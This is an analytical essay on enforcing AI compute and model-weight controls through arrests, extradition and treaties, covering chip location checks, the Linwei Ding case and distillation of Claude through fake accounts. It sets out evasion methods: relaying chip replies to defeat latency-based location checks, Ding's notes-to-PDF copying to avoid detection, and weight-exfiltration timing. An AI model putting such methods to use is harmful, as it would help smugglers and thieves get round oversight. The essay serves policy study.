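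| Location reporting | Exporter who omits the tracking, or operator who moves a chip or fakes its signal | Exporter mostly in the US; operator abroad | Signed replies from the chip, or their absence | Faking a signal might count as fraud |
| Large training runs | Directors and engineers of the developer | Wherever the company or its cluster is | Power use, billing records, chip inventories, staff | Not yet, but a treaty could change this |

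### Remote access

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access regulates chips, not cloud services. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence once a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the chips over several linked sites. The rule also covers a later change of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale.

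Suppose an operator in Malaysia lawfully buys H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. American prosecutors could call this an unlicensed transfer and charge the operator under ECRA. A Malaysian judge would see a Malaysian company renting out its own machines and would have trouble finding a matching local crime. If the tenant had used a Singaporean front company and lied about who owned it, prosecutors could allege fraud. But their suspect would then be the tenant's manager, who may never leave China.

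Investigators would find evidence more easily than suspects. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much power, in order to bill them. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job among several providers, so that no provider's records show all of it.

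The Bureau of Industry and Security mainly threatens people abroad with administrative measures. According to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), foreigners who help evade the rule risk Entity List entries and temporary export bans, and countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter licensing. An operator who must buy new chips every few years may fear a supply ban more than a distant indictment.

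Congress may give BIS wider powers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to remote access. People who sold remote access without a required licence would then face the same criminal penalties as people who export chips without one. The pending AI Overwatch Act also contains language on overseas cloud access. Neither bill would make selling remote access a crime under Malaysian law.

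### The bills on location and training

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures will probably become law.

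The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives Commerce a year to do so and a choice of several methods, including periodic inspections and signals from the chip. Rehman argues that inspections must be random, because operators who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill.

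The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Commerce writes the requirements into its export rules, wilful breaches would probably fall under ECRA. Most of the exporters are American companies, so prosecutors would seldom need extradition to enforce the requirements.

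No US federal law limits large training runs. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to government testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day but no prison terms. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass it. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers who sell in Europe and places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it punishes breaches with fines and doesn't forbid the training.

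An American developer who broke a future limit would be easy to arrest. A foreign developer would be as hard to extradite as a foreign chip broker, and a fraud charge would be less likely to fit, because someone who trains a model on their own chips with their own money does not have to lie to anyone.

### Location records as proof

A location check could alert investigators within days, whereas they now rebuild a chip's route from shipping and payment records long afterwards. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so every 100 km adds a millisecond to the round trip. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 25 milliseconds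 to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

Honest replies are sometimes slow, however, so the server has to allow extra time. A smuggler can use this allowance by leaving a relay in Kuala Lumpur that passes the messages to Shenzhen and back. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate the distance a relay can hide as

hidden distance = speed in fibre × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

One proposal is to build a fast 5G radio into the chip's package, which cut the time allowance to 2.6 milliseconds in simulation. By the formula, smugglers could then hide a relay of at most 260 km, too short to disguise a move from Malaysia to China. With ordinary 5G they could hide a much longer relay, and the simulated checks did not reject every reply until the relay reached 2,000 km. No chip with the fast radio built in is on sale, and the simulation covered a cell with no other traffic.

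A late reply does not prove a crime. In this design, an honest chip misses the time limit about once in 1,000 checks, and the system flags a chip after nine misses in 1,000. If misses are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest chip is about one in a million per 1,000 checks. With a million chips in service, the system would still flag about one honest chip in each round of 1,000 checks. A flag would justify an inspection or a search warrant, but a jury would need more evidence to convict.

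It would be harder to prove in court who moved the chip and whether they knew it was illegal. Location records could help indirectly. If a manufacturer tells a reseller that the last 50 servers have stopped responding from Thailand, the reseller cannot plausibly claim ignorance when the next 50 disappear. Witnesses can say more about intent, and a bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would reward people who report smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

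Location records could also make extradition easier. Singapore's police could not trace servers beyond the country's borders and have waited more than a year for American records. A chipmaker could give location data to investigators in several countries at once. Someone who sets up a relay to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia has also deceived the manufacturer. Courts that doubt an American licence offence justifies extradition may accept a charge based on that deception, although some, like Canada's, would also ask whether it put anyone's money at risk.

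A chip's failure to respond is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China, broken or still in its box. Avellar and Grunewald warn that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Faisal reports that Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American audits. But the software runs on the operator's machines, and the operator can remove it. A law requiring operators to keep their chips reporting would make any unexplained failure to report a breach in itself.

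Regulators can also demand that customers return chips for testing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing specific chips at random and giving short notice. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly fooled people who read serial numbers, but they would have failed a laboratory test.

### How treaties make other states act

Some treaties solve the problem of double criminality by requiring every member to outlaw the same act. One is the UN's nuclear terrorism convention of 2005, which the US, China and Russia have all joined. Its members must outlaw acts such as possessing radioactive material with the intent to kill. A member that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite them or, "without exception whatsoever", refer the case to its own prosecutors. This applies even if the suspect is a foreigner who acted abroad.

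The convention also removes other obstacles to extradition. Members must treat the listed crimes as extraditable under their existing treaties and cannot refuse a request by calling the crime political. For extradition, they treat an offence as if it had also happened in the territory of the state claiming jurisdiction. A similar clause for chips would defeat the objection that a sale from Malaysia to China took place outside the United States.

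An older convention, on the physical protection of nuclear material, is a closer model for smuggling. An amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016 requires the members that have accepted it to punish people who move nuclear material across a border without lawful authority. A similar agreement on chips would require Thailand, for example, to prosecute or extradite a broker found there who had sent servers out of Malaysia without a Malaysian permit. It might not cover a broker who broke only American rules unless the members agreed on whose permission counted.

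UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, was quicker than a treaty because states did not have to ratify it. It obliges every UN member to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to enforce export controls with criminal or civil penalties, but it does not require extradition. China could veto any similar resolution on AI chips. In July, it denounced the three American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

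A country may be able to detain a suspect but not prosecute him if his conduct isn't a crime there, as happened in Malaysia. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, ordered parts for Libya's nuclear programme from a Malaysian factory for the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Malaysia held him from 2004 to 2008 under a law that allowed detention without trial, but never charged him. In 2010 it passed the Strategic Trade Act, which punishes unlicensed exports of sensitive goods. It used that act in 2025 to require permits for American AI chips.

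Proposals for AI agreements that contain an extradite-or-prosecute clause are hard to find. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. Its examples of enforcement are customer checks and chip licensing beforehand, and seizures and fines afterwards. Such proposals concentrate on preventing or detecting the training, and leave open what a state should do with an offender who arrives from abroad. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, does not oblige its parties to create crimes or extradite anyone.

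### A banned cluster in a third country

Suppose a treaty bans unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and includes an extradite-or-prosecute clause. A private company whose director comes from a state that has not joined installs 20,000 H100s, bought through front companies, in a warehouse in another country. The run needs about five months and 30 megawatts. In the second month, the local grid operator notices the load. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot show whether a site is training AI or, say, modelling the climate, but a technician at the site gives the authorities photographs and the training logs.

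If the host country has joined the treaty, the case should succeed. The director has committed a crime on its soil, so it has jurisdiction whatever the director's nationality. Local police can cut the power, seize the chips and arrest the director if present. The host can then try the director or extradite them to another member with jurisdiction. It may face retaliation from the director's home state, as Canada did after arresting Meng Wanzhou, and an extradite-or-prosecute clause does not oblige other members to share that burden.

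If the host has not joined, the training may be legal there. The US could still ask for the director's arrest for exporting the chips without a license and lying to their suppliers. A local court might accept only the fraud charge, and the rule of specialty would then limit the trial to that charge. If the chips were Chinese-made and the company had bought them honestly, the US would have neither charge, and the case would fail at this point.

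The director may also go home before anyone acts. The home state has no duty to surrender its citizen, so the case stalls until the director travels to a member state. Police there would have to make an arrest, and the government would have to extradite or prosecute. Defence lawyers would object that the members were applying a treaty to a citizen of one non-member for conduct in another. Courts have accepted such jurisdiction over hijackers and hostage-takers, whose acts are crimes almost everywhere, but they might hesitate over a training run that was legal where it took place.

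Even a successful arrest could come too late to stop the training run. The European extraditions over electronics for Russia took between nine and 29 months, while this run would take five. Cutting the power in the second month would stop the training, but an arrest a year later would only punish the people responsible, and by then others might have copied the finished model. Arrest would be most useful against the next project, because it would remove people who know how to acquire chips and run a cluster in secret.

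### Private brokers and state programmes

Arrests are better suited to private intermediaries than to state programmes, because intermediaries travel, keep money abroad and usually have no government willing to bargain for them. A state programme can keep its engineers at home, replace anyone it loses, seize foreigners to exchange and claim immunity for officials. The legal instruments reflect this division. Resolution 1540 defines the non-state actors it targets as people acting without a state's lawful authority, and the nuclear terrorism convention largely excludes the official duties of armed forces.

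Many cases will fall between these extremes. Meng was an executive of a private company, but Beijing fought for her release as if she were a senior official. A government that regards AI as vital to its security may do the same for the head of an AI laboratory, even if the laboratory is privately owned.

Against a state programme, location and power records would help other governments show that the state had cheated, rather than help them catch individuals. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware should aim to reveal tampering, much as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no device can be completely secure against a determined state. Other governments could then decide how to respond.

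The Khan network included both kinds of offender. Switzerland extradited Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had worked with the network, to Germany, where a court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison in 2008. In 2004 Pakistan pardoned Khan, who had run its uranium enrichment programme, and it never let foreign investigators question him.

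## Could arrests enforce controls on model weights?

A government that finds a banned training run in time can stop it by cutting the power. Once the run ends, the model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. In January 2025 the US wrote a rule that controlled exports of some weights, but it never enforced the rule and has since withdrawn it. Prosecutors therefore rely on laws against stealing secrets and breaking into computers to punish the theft of weights. Foreign courts accept such charges more readily than export charges. In the most similar completed case, a Google engineer named Linwei Ding stole chip and software designs and received a sentence of one day less than a year.

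### A file instead of a crate

Agents may stop a smuggled server at a warehouse, an airport or customs, but model weights can leave a country without a freight shipment. The Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that model would take up about 3 terabytes, which could fit on a portable drive or be sent abroad over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in under seven hours.

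Arrests can punish people who steal model weights and may deter others, but they cannot undo a transfer. Police can take a server away from its buyer, but when they seize a drive containing weights, they can rarely be sure that no other copies exist.

A recipient of stolen weights still needs chips to run them. Holding one copy of a 3-terabyte model in memory takes about 38 H100s, and a company that wants to serve many customers needs thousands. Chip controls therefore limit what the recipient can do with the weights, though estimates of the number of chips already smuggled are far higher than 38.

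Stolen weights also lose value as newer models appear, so by the time another country extradites the thief, the stolen model might be out of date.

### The control that never took effect

The 2025 rule covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer*. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the licence requirement applied worldwide and that a dedicated foreign direct product rule extended it to some weights produced abroad. BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since controlling them would have achieved little.

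Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. But the text stayed in the regulations, and BIS did not say what would happen to the part on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge the risk themselves. BIS repealed the framework in its November 2026 rule on remote access, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

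As of December 2026, the US has no licence requirement specifically for model weights. Older rules still restrict some transfers, because unpublished weights count as technology under the EAR and many companies on the Entity List may not receive anything subject to the EAR. An engineer could probably still be charged under ECRA for sending a laboratory's weights to Huawei, but probably not for sending them to an unlisted start-up in Shenzhen, unless the engineer knew of a military use.

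The controls do not cover published weights. Z.AI, Moonshot and other Chinese companies have put the weights of strong models online for anyone to download, and American export rules do not stop them. Jailing someone for exporting a closed model makes little sense if a published model is about as good, so controls on weights are useful only for the few models that are clearly better than the published ones.

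American prosecutors have tried before to treat a published file as an illegal export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, when US law classed strong encryption as a munition. The program soon spread over the internet to users around the world. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Anyone charged with publishing weights would probably also raise a free-speech defence, as encryption researchers did in the 1990s.

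### Three ways to charge one theft

Suppose someone copies unpublished weights from a laboratory in California, gives them to a company in Shenzhen and is later arrested in London. American prosecutors could describe this as an unlicensed export, as theft of a trade secret (or its more serious form, economic espionage) or as a computer intrusion.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count | Would it meet double criminality? |
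|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed export | A licence requirement and a wilful breach of it | 20 years | Seldom, since few states control weights |
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret, knowing or intending that it would benefit a foreign government | 15 years | Often, but the suspect may call the request political |
| Theft of trade secrets | Theft of a protected secret for someone else's economic benefit | 10 years | Usually |
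| Computer intrusion | Access to a computer without permission | 5 years for a first offence committed for profit | Almost always |

Of the possible charges, an export violation is the weakest basis for extradition, as it is for chips. A new American rule on model weights would not make transferring them a crime in Britain.

Intrusion is the safest charge. About 80 states have joined the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which obliges them to outlaw unauthorised access and make it extraditable. But the charge often does not fit an employee, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to open a file do not commit this crime by opening it for a bad reason. The charge works if the thief in California was a hacker, but if the thief was a researcher who used the weights every day, it probably fails in the US before any foreign judge considers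 it.

The researcher could be charged with trade-secret theft, which most countries with large technology industries punish. England is an exception because a court held in *Oxford v Moss* (1979) that information is not property that can be stolen. The student in that case had taken an exam paper, read it and meant to return it. A London judge would have to match the American charge with another offence, such as fraud by abuse of position, which an employee who copies an employer's secrets would usually have committed too.

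Countries can also extradite people for economic espionage. Belgium surrendered the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun on charges of conspiring and attempting to steal American jet-engine secrets for China. He was charged with theft as well as espionage, which gave the court an ordinary crime to compare with Belgian law. Prosecutors in a weights case would benefit from charging both, because a link to a foreign government is difficult to prove, as prosecutors found in Ding's case.

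### The Google engineer

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and began uploading its confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Prosecutors said he copied the material into the notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid notice. He took thousands of pages. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government counted 105 documents as trade secrets, covering how Google designs its chips and links them into supercomputers that train AI models. He took no model weights, but the material would have helped a competitor produce its own.

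While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 2024, and FBI agents searched his home just before he was due to leave. If they had come a few days later, he would have been in China, where US agents could not arrest him.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. His lawyers argued that he copied notes to remember his own work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone, The Wire China reported. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

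Chhabria accepted that Ding had committed theft. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, MLex reported, but thought the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. If the ruling survives the Justice Department's appeal, prosecutors will struggle to win an espionage conviction against anyone who steals weights for a private Chinese laboratory unless they can show what that person knew about the laboratory's ties to the state.

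On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding had faced up to ten years on each theft count. A Seoul court gave seven years to the former Samsung manager who passed memory-chip technology to CXMT. The cases differ, because CXMT received the technology and nobody proved that Zhisuan used Google's, but Ding's sentence may not deter other engineers much.

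The case may also be a rare example of an arrest that came in time. The known copies were in Ding's own account, and investigators found them before he left. But investigators could not prove that no other copy existed. A thief who had taken model weights could have passed on a ready-to-use copy.

On 19 October the State Department used the 2023 trade-secret law to sanction Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which had bought shares in Zhisuan, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in reply. The sanctions freeze the entities' US assets and forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). That could hurt an investment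 firm that wants dollars. The US government is not known to have sanctioned any individual in the affair, including Ding's business partner in China, although the law allows it.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can reproduce much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Laboratories routinely distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

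In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Anthropic reported further large-scale attempts in October and restricted the editing of past conversations, which had helped people extract the model's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the American accusations unfounded and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

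No American statute makes distillation a crime in itself, and breaking a website's terms of service is normally a civil matter. A charge of stealing trade secrets would be hard to sustain over answers that the laboratory sells to any customer, though the argument is stronger for reasoning that it deliberately hides. Wire fraud is a more promising charge if the customer lied about its identity or location. A Canadian judge would ask whether the lie had put the laboratory's money at risk, but might still accept the charge, because a rival that trains on the answers can take the laboratory's customers.

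The government's present powers are mostly administrative. Just Security, an American law journal, proposes Entity List entries followed by a new sanctions order under IEEPA. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also suggests using the trade-secret law, which could target chief executives and directors by name. Officials would first have to decide that distillation counts as theft of a trade secret. Zhou reports that the US had put no company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October 2026.

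Congress is considering clearer powers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved by 43 votes to none in April, would have officials identify those responsible and put them on the Entity List, and would let the president block their property. Violations would carry IEEPA's existing penalties, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*. A supplier who dealt with a blocked company could therefore go to prison, while the engineer who wrote the questions would face sanctions at most. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the aim but warns that the bill could discourage legitimate research. Senators introduced their own bill, the BLADE Act, in August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). Neither bill is known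 to have become law.

### Who could be caught

An insider at an American laboratory is the easiest person to arrest while they are in the country. Ding took months to copy documents, but someone with access to weights might copy them overnight and fly abroad the next morning. Police could arrest them before they left only if the laboratory noticed the copying almost at once. As in the chip trade, the threat of arrest probably works best on insiders.

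A hired hacker never needs to enter the US, but may go on holiday abroad, as Xu Zewei did before Italy extradited him. The intrusion charge fits such a hacker, and nearly every court would recognise it. But naming hackers publicly warns them to stay at home. The US Treasury has sanctioned Zhou Shuai and his Shanghai company, which it says has employed several hackers backed by China. Freezing American assets has little effect on hackers who have none.

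Arrests are even harder to use against state officers. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, travelled to Belgium only because American investigators arranged a meeting there with an engineer he hoped to recruit. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, and he went home in a prisoner exchange two years later. Beijing would probably try even harder to recover an officer who had stolen a leading model.

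The executive who deploys stolen weights has the most to lose from sanctions. The trade-secret law also punishes anyone who knowingly receives a stolen secret, and it applies abroad if part of the crime took place in the US. But the crime is hard to prove, because a company can train the stolen model further, rename it and let customers see only its answers. Investigators might recognise unusual behaviour that the two models share, but distillation can produce the same resemblance. They would also have to show that the executive knew where the weights came from. Evidence from a defector or a seized laptop would help more than any comparison of outputs.

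### Guarding the file or punishing the thief

Some people conclude that governments should focus on security at the laboratories, because only prevention keeps weights secret. Laboratories can let fewer employees reach a complete copy and limit how fast data leaves their systems. At 10 megabits a second, the 3-terabyte file that took less than seven hours to send would take four weeks, which gives someone time to notice.

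The best recent evidence for prevention concerns distillation. In November, anonymous sources told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards at American laboratories had helped delay Z.AI's flagship model, which it had planned to release that month. No arrests were involved. The sources gave the safeguards as only one cause, and blocking suspicious customers is easier than keeping out a state's best hackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the think tank RAND, listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that protection against the most capable states would take years of work and government help.

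Defenders of prosecution can reply that a thief who risks nothing can keep trying, so the laboratory has to stop every attempt. A laboratory also cannot search a suspect's home, seize an account abroad or offer a lighter sentence for naming the buyers. FBI agents reached Ding before his flight, and Google's guards could not have stopped him from boarding it.

For weights, the case for security is still stronger than the case for arrests, because a late arrest recovers a smuggled server more often than a secret. Prosecution also depends on security. Google did not notice Ding's first uploads for more than a year, and a laboratory that keeps poor records of who opened its weights may never be able to tell the police whom to arrest.
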